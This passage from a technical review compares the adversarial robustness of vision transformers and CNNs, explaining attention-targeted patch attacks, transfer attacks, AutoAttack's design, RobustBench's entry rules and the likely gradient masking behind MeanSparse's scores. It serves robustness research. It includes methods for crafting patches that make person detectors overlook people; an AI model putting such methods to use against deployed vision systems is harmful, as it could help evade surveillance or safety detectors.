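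Data volume isn't the whole explanation, though. Imagenette has roughly 13,000 pictures, about 1% of ImageNet's total and fewer than CIFAR-10, so volume alone should give CNNs a bigger lead there. But Mo and colleagues got 71.8% for a small Swin and 61.0% for ResNet-50 on Imagenette, while on CIFAR-10 the ResNet won by 49.0% to 44.0%. They suspect that resolution explains the difference, since transformer designs like Swin assume large pictures with objects of many sizes. Pretraining may explain it instead, because the transformers had first learned from all of ImageNet, which contains the same kind of photographs as Imagenette but looks quite unlike CIFAR-10's thumbnails. If so, the amount of relevant data still matters, but most of it isn't in the final training set. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

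The accounts also differ on what goes wrong without extra data. Wu and colleagues blame overfitting. Mo and colleagues found that a ViT trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 resisted attacks on only about 30% of its own training images, which is underfitting. Mo and colleagues trained for 40 epochs and Wu and colleagues for 1,000, so both could be right if the ViT underfits early in training and overfits later.

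Robust pre-training on ImageNet nearly eliminates the difference between the designs. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their ConvNeXts on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and compared them with the XCiTs of Debenedetti and colleagues. The small ConvNeXt scored 56.0% and the small XCiT 56.1%, while the large ConvNeXt scored 58.2% and the large XCiT 57.6%.

On ImageNet, the lead of transformers is mostly a lead over older CNNs. The Wide-ResNet-50-2 in the comparison above is from 2020, and ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, with around 90 million weights each, are level. Only the billion-weight ViT is clearly ahead, and there is no convolutional network of similar size to compare it with. Synthetic images have so far helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, describe the gains from earlier attempts as limited. When they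 scaled up the synthetic data and the networks, the training loss began to oscillate and the networks overfitted to the attacks. They had to control this before more data could help.

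## Attacks designed for vision transformers

PGD and AutoAttack predate the vision transformer and aren't designed to manipulate its attention, so a transformer's score under these attacks could overstate its robustness. Several teams have since designed attacks for transformers, most of which change a single 16×16-pixel patch, or 0.5% of a 224×224 image. Such a patch can fool some transformers on nearly every image. Transformers usually do worse than CNNs against these concentrated changes, even where they do better against faint changes to the whole image.

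### Why ordinary gradients miss the attention weights

An attention layer multiplies each patch's vector by three learned matrices, giving a query, a key and a value. If the rows of $X$ are the vectors, one attention head computes

$$\text{Head}(X) = A(X)\,X W_V, \qquad A(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q\,(X W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. Row $i$ of $A(X)$ lists how patch $i$ divides its attention among all the patches, as shares that add up to one.

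An attacker can therefore change the output in two ways, through the values or through the attention weights. By the product rule, the gradient has a term for each:

$$\nabla_X \text{Head}(X) = \big[(\nabla_X A(X))\,X + A(X)\,\mathbf{1}_X\big]\,W_V$$

The left term accounts for changes in the attention weights, while the right term treats them as fixed. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) measured both terms in trained ViTs and DeiTs. In most layers, the left term was typically about 20 times smaller than the right. It was larger in the last few layers, but a gradient has to pass through all the earlier layers to reach the pixels. PGD on the usual loss therefore behaves almost as if the attention weights were constant.

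The softmax causes this because it is very flat in places. Suppose a query scores all 197 keys (196 patches and the class token) equally, so each gets about 0.5% of the attention. Raising one key's score by 0.1 increases its share to only 0.56%, but raising it by 8 increases its share to 94%. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny step, so it does little to steer PGD in that direction at the start. The effect resembles gradient masking, though it is not a deliberate defence.

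Lovisotto and colleagues argue that one patch can change the attention scores a lot, because training makes the query and key matrices amplify small changes. In the first layer of ViT-B, the combined matrix can stretch an input by a factor of at most about 0.8 before training and 61 afterwards. In DeiT-B, this maximum reaches 175. The queries also tend to lie close together and far from the keys, so moving one key towards them can make almost all of the queries attend to it at once.

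### Attention-Fool

Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term to the usual classification loss $L_{\text{CE}}$. For a single head, it amounts to

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} B_{j i^*}$$

Here $B$ holds the scores before the softmax, $n$ is the number of queries and $i^*$ is the attacked patch. The new term grows at the same rate no matter how little attention the patch gets, so the attack no longer stalls where the softmax is flat. The full version combines all heads and layers with a smooth maximum, which lets the attack concentrate on the most vulnerable ones. Another version counts only the class token's query, because the network computes its class scores from that token.

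Lovisotto and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, placing a patch in the top left corner and running 250 steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "attention loss" refers to the class-token version. With momentum, each step follows a running average of recent gradients, which is a general improvement to PGD and isn't specific to attention.

| Network | Clean | Usual loss | With attention loss | Usual loss, momentum | With attention loss, momentum |
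|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | – | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel pictures | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel pictures | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

The attention loss lowers accuracy for every transformer in the table, so the usual loss overstated their robustness. But adding momentum alone lowers accuracy about as much for the ViTs and far more for the DeiTs. Once the attack uses momentum, the attention loss lowers accuracy by a further 11 points for the ViT-B that takes larger images, but by only one point for the corresponding DeiT-B. Plain PGD therefore missed much of the vulnerability because its optimiser was weak. The usual loss had already reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 13.5%, which was enough to show that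 the model was vulnerable without a special loss.

The corner position favours the CNN. When the patch moves to the centre, ResNet-50 falls from 49.0% to 31.1%, while the transformers change much less. DeiT-B with 384-pixel pictures then does better than ResNet-50, keeping at least 42.3% against every version of the attack. But its patch covers only 0.17% of the larger picture, so this comparison is also uneven. At equal picture size, the transformers still do worse than ResNet-50.

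The attention loss made a much bigger difference against DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a CNN into a transformer. The patch was meant to make DETR miss objects, and it covered less than 0.64% of the picture. On 100 photographs, the usual loss lowered one version's mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 54.4 to 31.8, while adding the attention loss lowered it to 2.1.

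These attacks could set the pixels in the patch to any value, and the networks had ordinary training. The results therefore don't show that AutoAttack overstates the ℓ∞ scores of adversarially trained transformers, which are measured with each pixel changing by at most 4/255.

### Concentrated and spread-out changes

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for the kinds of image changes to which transformers are more vulnerable than CNNs. Their Patch-Fool attack first finds the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer. It then changes that patch's pixels by any amount over 250 steps, using a loss that rewards both misclassification and attention to the patch. CNNs have no attention weights, so for them the attack picks the patch with the largest average gradient.

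They also tried limiting how much each pixel could change, or how many pixels could change. All figures are accuracy in percent on 2,500 ImageNet pictures:

| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by up to 0.001 (20-step PGD) | 53.7 | 35.0 |
| One patch, by up to 8/255 | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| One patch, by up to 32/255 | 45.8 | 35.2 |
| One patch, by up to 128/255 | 14.5 | 24.6 |
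| One patch, without limit | 6.3 | 24.0 |
| 0.4% of pixels, all in one patch | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| 0.4% of pixels, anywhere in the picture | 6.8 | 0.4 |

The transformer is more accurate than the CNN when the changes are weak or scattered, but less accurate when they are strong and concentrated in one patch. The last two rows show this most clearly because the attacker changes the same number of pixels in both. Spreading the changed pixels over the whole image lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.5% to almost zero, below DeiT-S's.

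Targeting attention accounts for only a small part of Patch-Fool's success. With a randomly chosen patch and the usual loss, DeiT-B's accuracy falls to 24.8%. Choosing the patch by attention lowers it to 22.1%, and adding the attention loss lowers it to 19.0%. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that this loss has the gradient problem described above, because it uses the attention weights after the softmax. In their set-up, with the patch fixed in the corner, it reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 17.5%, compared with 3.1% for the usual loss with momentum.

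Adversarial training on small changes to the whole image also helps against patch attacks. Fu and colleagues trained two small networks with a fast single-step method and a perturbation limit of 4/255. With one attacked patch, accuracy rose from 4.0% to 22.5% for DeiT-Ti and from 12.7% to 23.5% for ResNet-18. With two attacked patches, DeiT-Ti was again clearly less accurate than ResNet-18, at 6.3% against 11.6%, although it was more accurate under whole-image PGD.

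In their main comparison, Fu and colleagues used the official pretrained networks, so DeiT-S and ResNet-50 differed in training as well as design. This probably exaggerates the transformer's lead when the changes to an image are faint. With AutoAttack at 0.001, they found DeiT-S 26 points ahead of ResNet-50, while Bai and colleagues had found a gap of only four points when they trained the two networks more similarly.

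### Attacked patches and corrupted patches

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, removed that difference by training ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-S. They altered patches of images that both networks classified correctly, and counted how often this fooled each network. Some patches contained an optimised attack, with no limit on the pixel values. Others contained natural corruptions such as noise or blur at the highest severity, with results averaged over 15 types.

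| Patches changed, out of 196 | ResNet-50 fooled | DeiT-S fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attacked | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 attacked | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 attacked | 87.2% | 100% |
| 32 corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| All 196 corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |

A single attacked patch fools the transformer twice as often as the CNN, but corrupting half of the picture fools the transformer less than half as often as the CNN. Bai and colleagues, however, found that texture patches fooled the two networks about equally often once both were trained with the same augmentation. The results for patches probably differ because Bai and colleagues covered the picture with textures, while Gu and colleagues optimised every pixel in a patch that lined up exactly with the transformer's grid.

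The attack works better when the adversarial patch lines up with one of the transformer's own patches. When Gu and colleagues placed it at random positions, so that it overlapped several of them, it fooled DeiT-S 47.9% of the time instead of 61.5%. A finished attack also stopped working when they shifted it by one pixel (2.5% success on DeiT-tiny), but kept some of its effect when they shifted it by 16 pixels onto the next patch (29.2%).

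They attribute both halves of the table to attention. A transformer can give a blurred or noisy patch little weight and rely on the rest of the picture, but an attacker can optimise a patch to draw attention, and its content then spreads to all the other patches. Comparisons with other designs support this. MLP-Mixer, which divides the picture into patches but has no attention, was about as hard to fool as a ResNet. Swin, whose attention covers only small windows, was too, although it had done worse than other transformers against faint changes to the whole picture.

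The direct measurements are weaker evidence. Gu and colleagues found that the gradient of the correct class was largest inside the attacked patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-S, compared with 0.17% for ResNet-50. The difference is large, but even in DeiT-S the largest gradient was usually outside the patch. Either the patch often succeeds without dominating the network's attention, or the gradient is a poor measure of attention.

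They also tried a simple remedy, dividing the scores by a temperature $T > 1$ before the softmax. This evens out the attention weights, so one patch can't easily receive nearly all the attention. It made ViTs harder to fool and reduced clean accuracy only slightly, but it barely helped Swin.

The two teams still disagree about whether transformers are more robust to faint changes to a single patch. With changes limited to 8/255, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-tiny 11.2% of the time and ResNet-18 only 2.9%. At the same limit, Fu and colleagues found the opposite for the same two designs, with DeiT more robust by 12 points. Only Gu's team trained the two networks alike, and Fu's team chose the most influential patch instead of treating all positions equally. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, so it is uncertain whether transformers have an advantage here.

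### Transfer between CNNs and transformers

All of these patch attacks require the network's weights. An attacker without them could still try a transfer attack from a CNN. Fu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mahmood and colleagues that found adversarial examples didn't readily transfer between CNNs and transformers. That made transformers look safer in practice and suggested that a system could gain protection by using both designs.

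More recent attacks have changed this. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. The table below shows the share of 1,000 pictures that each target mislabelled when attacks were computed on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. VGG-16 is another CNN, and the last column is an adversarially trained network.

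| Attack on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% |
| Ten steps | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| Random resizing and padding (DIM) | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 41.4% |
| Shuffled and rotated blocks (BSR) | 96.8% | 54.3% | 84.7% | 44.8% |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% |
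| Random transformations and perturbations (OPS) | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

Wang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to overfitting, meaning that the attack exploits peculiarities of the network it was computed on. When the attack is computed on ResNet-50, ten steps fool that network 99.6% of the time and one step only 49.2%, but the one-step attack works better on every other network with ordinary training. The extra steps exploit features that the other networks don't share. In a white-box test, a one-step attack outperforming a ten-step one would instead suggest gradient masking.

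Overfitting alone doesn't explain why the plain attack works so much better on VGG-16 than on ViT. One possible reason, which the benchmark doesn't test, is that ViTs are less sensitive to fine detail, as Shao and colleagues reported. An attack that relies on such detail would lose much of its effect on a transformer.

The more successful methods prevent the attack from relying on details of one network. Momentum smooths the attack's direction from step to step. DIM and BSR alter the picture before computing each gradient, for example by resizing it or shuffling its blocks, so the attack has to work on many versions of it. MEF looks for changes that keep the loss high throughout their neighbourhood, because those are more likely to work on another network. OPS combines random transformations with random perturbations and raises the success rate on ViT from 7.5% for the plain attack to 90.6%.

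Other attacks start from a transformer and change how the gradient flows back through it. PNAPA, for example, omits the gradient through the attention weights to make the attack less specific to one transformer. In white-box patch attacks, by contrast, Lovisotto and colleagues consider the near absence of this gradient a weakness. Attacks that PNAPA computes on ViT fool Swin 64.2% of the time and ResNet-50 47.3% of the time. LL2S, the strongest method of this kind on average, reaches 92.7% and 76.8%.

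The adversarially trained network's error rate stays close to 40% under most attacks, strong or weak, which suggests that it mislabels nearly that many images without any attack and that most transfer attacks add few errors. OPS raises the rate to 60.9%, still far below the 90.6% for ViT. An ordinary transformer is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training, even against an attacker who has never seen its weights.

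The 16/255 budget is four times the usual one for ImageNet, so these success rates would be lower in a standard test. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer methods did no better than older ones, and suspect that the inventors of the newer methods had compared them with weak alternatives.

### Patches that imitate creased clothing

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted a method for fooling CNN-based person detectors to four ViT-B/16 networks. A patch worn by a real person would have to work while the fabric folds and the light changes, so they randomly rotated and resized each patch, changed its brightness and added creases while optimising it. One part of the loss kept the patch looking like a natural picture.

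They had first fine-tuned the four networks to decide whether a picture shows a person. The patches made the networks overlook the person in the following share of pictures:

| Network | Success rate of the attack | Optimisation steps |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 40.04% | 3,024 |
| DINOv3 | 65.17% | 5,328 |
| ViT, described as pre-trained on ImageNet-1k | 66.40% | 4,015 |
| DINO | 99.97% | 3,039 |

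DINO and its successor DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images before fine-tuning. Cools and colleagues conclude that the size and method of pre-training strongly influence resistance to patches. That is plausible, but they tested only one network of each kind, and the attack on the most resistant one used the fewest optimisation steps. DINOv3's accuracy without a patch is also uncertain, since they report it as 81.0% in one place and 94.2% in another.

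The success rates are hard to compare with those on ImageNet because the task has only two classes, so anything that hides enough of the person can change the answer to "no person". The patches were also large, at 30 to 60% of the picture's size. Even if that refers to the length of a side, they covered at least 9% of the picture, about 18 times the area of the single patches in the earlier attacks. Cools and colleagues left a comparison with random or plain patches of the same size to future work, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the optimised pattern.

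The paper describes the result as transfer from CNNs to transformers, but a separate patch appears to have been optimised for each transformer. If so, the method transferred, but the experiment doesn't show that a patch made for a CNN would fool a transformer. The patches were also tested only digitally, so the success rates don't show how well a printed patch would work on someone's clothes.

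## RobustBench and AutoAttack: what the leaderboard measures

Teams that publish an adversarially trained network usually report its accuracy under AutoAttack, and many submit it to RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on that test. AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every network, so results from different laboratories are comparable. But a fixed test can miss a weakness, as seems to have happened with MeanSparse, an add-on used by all the networks with the highest AutoAttack scores.

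### How APGD chooses its step size

PGD needs a step size, and a bad choice makes a network look more robust than it is. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss soon stops rising, so extra steps add little. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks therefore use APGD, which starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. The number of steps is the only setting left to choose, and AutoAttack sets it at 100.

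With a budget of 8/255, the first step size is 16/255, enough to carry a pixel value from one edge of its allowed range to the other. APGD then checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a check if either of these is true:

- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the best loss has not improved since.

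After halving, it restarts from the best image found so far. Each update combines three quarters of the new gradient step with a quarter of the previous move, which is a form of momentum.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With the usual cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was small. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the strongest PGD version and 54.0% under APGD. Changing APGD's loss lowered the average to 48.5%.

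### The fault in cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is the standard classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability $p_y$ that the network gives to the correct class $y$. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the gradient is almost zero. If the three highest logits are 10, 8 and 5, with the correct class first, the network gives that class a probability of about 0.88, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the ranking of the classes for any image, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the probability of the second class is now about $10^{-87}$, which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computer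 stores it as zero and $p_y$ as exactly 1. The gradient is then zero everywhere, and PGD doesn't move.

A network can end up like this by accident. Croce and Hein found that almost all gradient values were zero in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD work much better.

Their own remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i \;-\; z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

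Here $s_1$ is the highest logit of any class and $s_3$ the third highest. In the example, the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. With logits of 1,000, 800 and 500 it is still −0.4, because the factor of 100 cancels. The loss becomes positive only when another class has a higher logit than the correct one.

AutoAttack uses a version that aims at a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$L_{\text{DLR},\,t} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}$$

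The denominator has to change because $t$ may be the class with the third-highest score. With the old denominator, the numerator and denominator would then differ only in sign, and the loss would be stuck at −1. AutoAttack runs this attack nine times per image, once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

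### FAB and Square Attack

FAB, one of the other two attacks, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than the highest loss within the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and uses the gradients of the logits to find a change that crosses it. If the smallest change it finds is within the budget, the attack counts as successful. FAB also tries nine target classes.

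Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, checks the network's scores, and keeps the change if the scores have moved towards a wrong answer. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 such queries. Because the attack only compares the scores before and after each change, a defence that makes gradients useless does not stop it. It is usually weaker than the gradient attacks when gradients work.

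AutoAttack runs the four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on images that the earlier ones failed to make the network misclassify. The table below gives the robust accuracy Croce and Hein measured under each attack alone and under all four together. It covers two networks by Mądry and colleagues and three defences from teams led by Atzmon, Pang and Xiao. The perturbation budget is about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for handwritten digits.

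| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry, digits | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
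| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the first network, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other. On Pang's network, an evaluator who used only the cross-entropy attack would have reported 89% robust accuracy when the true figure is zero. On Xiao's network, FAB finds no adversarial examples and the attack without gradients does best, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. Across all 49 networks with fixed outputs, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points short of the best single attack, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points short.

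### Who may enter the leaderboard

RobustBench doesn't accept every kind of defence, because AutoAttack can't test every kind reliably. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

1. The gradient with respect to the image must, in general, not be zero. This rules out defences that round the input, such as thermometer encoding. Attacking them takes an approximation written for the particular defence.
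2. The network must contain no randomness. Random outputs make gradients erratic. The same image may also get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy would need a different definition.
3. The network must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Computing a gradient through such a loop is very difficult or very slow.

These rules exclude some potentially valuable research. Croce and colleagues concede that randomness can improve robustness and that the rules may bias the leaderboard. But the record of randomised defences supports their caution. When Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack by averaging 20 gradients per step, seven of nine results for such defences fell by more than ten points, including one that dropped from a claimed 47.6% to 9.9%.

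An entry also needs a public paper, and the team must share the trained weights so that the organisers can run the test themselves. The organisers can temporarily accept an entry without weights, but they mark it as unverified.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a network even when the network meets all three conditions. The organisers therefore added a warning that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient attacks. Xiao's network prompted the idea. Its inventors had claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack 30 times from different random starts instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.4%.

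The warning appears only if the black-box Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks, so it can miss a flawed defence that resists both. A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere later passed AutoAttack but was broken by an attack written for it.

For such cases the leaderboard has a second column, the best known robust accuracy, which gives the lowest accuracy reported under AutoAttack or any other attack. The two columns hardly differed for the leading networks of 2021. The top network had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in the second column. The difference is much larger for MeanSparse.

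### The highest scores

Bunzel's *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, ranks the networks on RobustBench by AutoAttack accuracy. In its tables, a network with MeanSparse leads in all four categories.

| Category | Architecture of the leader | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
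| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

(Some of Bunzel's figure captions contradict the tables. One puts the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 64%.)

The leaderboard lacks recent results. Bunzel notes that its newest network dates from 2024, and the CIFAR-10 table that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software listed nothing newer in May 2026. It omits the billion-weight ViT-g, with a reported 71.0% on ImageNet, and the ViT-L that reached about 75% on CIFAR-10. Networks appear only if someone submits them, so the top entry isn't necessarily the best published result.

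### MeanSparse

Sajjad Amini and colleagues designed MeanSparse in 2024 for networks that have already been through adversarial training. It needs no further training of the weights. For each channel of features inside the network, it uses the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the training images. It then replaces every feature value $a$ that lies close to the mean with the mean itself:

$$a \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

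The constant α sets the width of the band. In a channel with a mean of 0.50 and a band of 0.10 on either side, an attack that moves a feature from 0.53 to 0.58 has no effect on that feature, because both values become 0.50. A feature of 0.90 passes through unchanged. The reasoning is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the object in the picture, but an attacker can combine thousands of them. The operator barely lowers clean accuracy, from 93.68% to 93.60% for the WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues.

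Inside the band, however, the output is constant, so its gradient is zero. Gradient attacks get no signal from features there, even when a slightly larger push would move a feature past the edge of the band, where the output jumps, for example from 0.50 to 0.61. The network as a whole still has non-zero gradients because other features lie outside the band, so it meets the leaderboard's first condition. But masked gradients could account for part of its AutoAttack score.

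The table from Croce and colleagues suggests that this is what happened. For older networks, its robust accuracies match the best known results instead of the AutoAttack ones. For MeanSparse, it has much lower figures than AutoAttack gives:

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, figure in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, ℓ∞ | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
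| RaWideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞ | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

In both rows the operator raises the AutoAttack score by one or two points, but the later figure is lower than the unmodified network's. Similarly, in the ℓ2 table, a WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse scored 87.28% under AutoAttack but ranks second, behind an ordinary adversarially trained one with 84.97%.

So somebody has almost certainly attacked MeanSparse successfully since it was published. The table doesn't identify the attack. An obvious candidate is the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding. For MeanSparse, that would mean leaving the operator out of the gradient calculation.

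The lower figures don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, since the unmodified networks may not have faced the same attack. But the claimed gain no longer holds, and 73.71% is the better figure to quote as the leaderboard's record for CIFAR-10. The 62.12% on ImageNet calls for the same caution because it depends on the same operator. Without that operator, the Swin-L scored about 59.6%.

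### The accuracy cost

The leaderboard ranks networks by robust accuracy alone. Bunzel calculated how much clean accuracy the 186 networks on it had given up, by comparing each with the best ordinary network and with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The gaps are averages in percentage points:

| Category | Networks | Mean clean | Mean robust | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to same architecture | Same, exact matches only |
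|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the same architecture is more informative, because the best ordinary networks are often much larger or were trained on far more images. Bunzel found a counterpart for 184 networks, but 94 of these matches are only approximate, because nobody has published an ordinary version of the architecture. All 94 are on the CIFAR datasets.

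Some of the matches are poor. Bunzel compares the robust WideResNet-70-16, a very large network, with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, which has a clean accuracy of 95.34%. In the same study, WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0% though it is also smaller than WideResNet-70-16, so an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would probably do better than its stand-in. The mismatch makes the loss of clean accuracy look too small, and it explains why the leading ℓ2 network appears slightly more accurate than an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, poor matches seem to make the loss look too large, since the gap shrinks from 17.5 to 14.0 points when only exact matches are counted, though that leaves just ten networks.

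The ImageNet gap may also be too small. For many of the ordinary networks in that comparison, Bunzel used the original weights from a standard software library, which also offers newer weights from a better training recipe.

Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can reduce the clean accuracy lost to robust training. An entry called MixedNUTS does this on CIFAR-10 and has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy in the table from Croce and colleagues. It scores 1.5 points higher than the best single network on clean images and four points lower under attack. That could be a good trade for a service that attackers rarely target, but it puts MixedNUTS in sixth place.

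### What one budget and one norm leave out

RobustBench tests each image at a single budget and records only whether the attack succeeded. An image that the network misclassifies after a change of 1/255 counts the same as one that requires a change of almost 8/255, so two networks with equal scores can behave very differently against a weaker attacker. A fuller record would be possible, since FAB already searches for the smallest successful change to each image.

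The norm matters just as much, since networks that tie in ℓ∞ can be 20 points apart in ℓ2. Natural disturbances can even reverse the order. In an example that Croce and colleagues include with their software, four CIFAR-10 networks classify 1,000 pictures covered in heavy artificial fog:

| Network | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Accuracy in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00% | 74.4% |
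| Engstrom (2019) | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| Rice (2020) | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| Carmon (2019) | 59.53% | 31.1% |

The ordinary network, which AutoAttack fools every time, is nearly twice as accurate in fog as the best of the three adversarially trained ones. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, but Croce and colleagues report that it helps on average across all the corruptions in the collection. Someone choosing a network for a roadside camera would still learn little from the ℓ∞ ranking about how well it works in fog.

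Croce and colleagues also found that robust accuracy varies widely between classes, which a single average hides. Deer are especially easy to attack in ℓ∞. The networks' confidence scores are also unreliable. When a well-calibrated network reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 21 percentage points for the adversarially trained networks, compared with four for the ordinary network. Most of the adversarially trained networks were right more often than their confidence suggested. Rescaling the confidence after training removes much of the gap, but not all.

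The leaderboard also assumes that the attacker has the network's weights. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested black-box attacks, which don't use those weights, on ImageNet networks from RobustBench. The best one succeeded only 12.5% of the time against the Swin-L under the present leader, and it had to be computed partly on another adversarially trained network to do that well. Using such a network raised success rates by at most 6.4 percentage points and made the attacks less effective against ordinary networks.

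To find out why, *RobustBlack* compared gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust networks resembled those of other robust networks more than those of ordinary ones, even when their architectures were very different. An attacker who uses an ordinary network's gradients to fool a robust network is therefore changing the image in the wrong directions. The white-box score probably underestimates the robustness of a system that keeps its weights secret, though weights can leak, and many robust networks are free to download.

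### Other measures

Croce and colleagues wrote in their original paper that they might add leaderboards for attacks on a few pixels, for several norms at once and for corruptions optimised against the network. In May 2026 their software page still described only ℓ∞, ℓ2 and common corruptions, and its latest news item was from May 2022. Other researchers have begun to cover what is missing.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) takes up the first of these, with an attacker who may change only $k$ pixels but may set them to any value. In most of the CIFAR-10 tests $k$ is 20, or 2% of the image, and for ImageNet it is 20, 50 or 100, at most 0.2%. The study tests the attack on nine CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks from RobustBench, including the transformer XCiT-S12. As the title indicates, the attack uses the gradient to propose changes and the loss to decide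 whether to keep them, which should make it less dependent on good gradients than PGD is.

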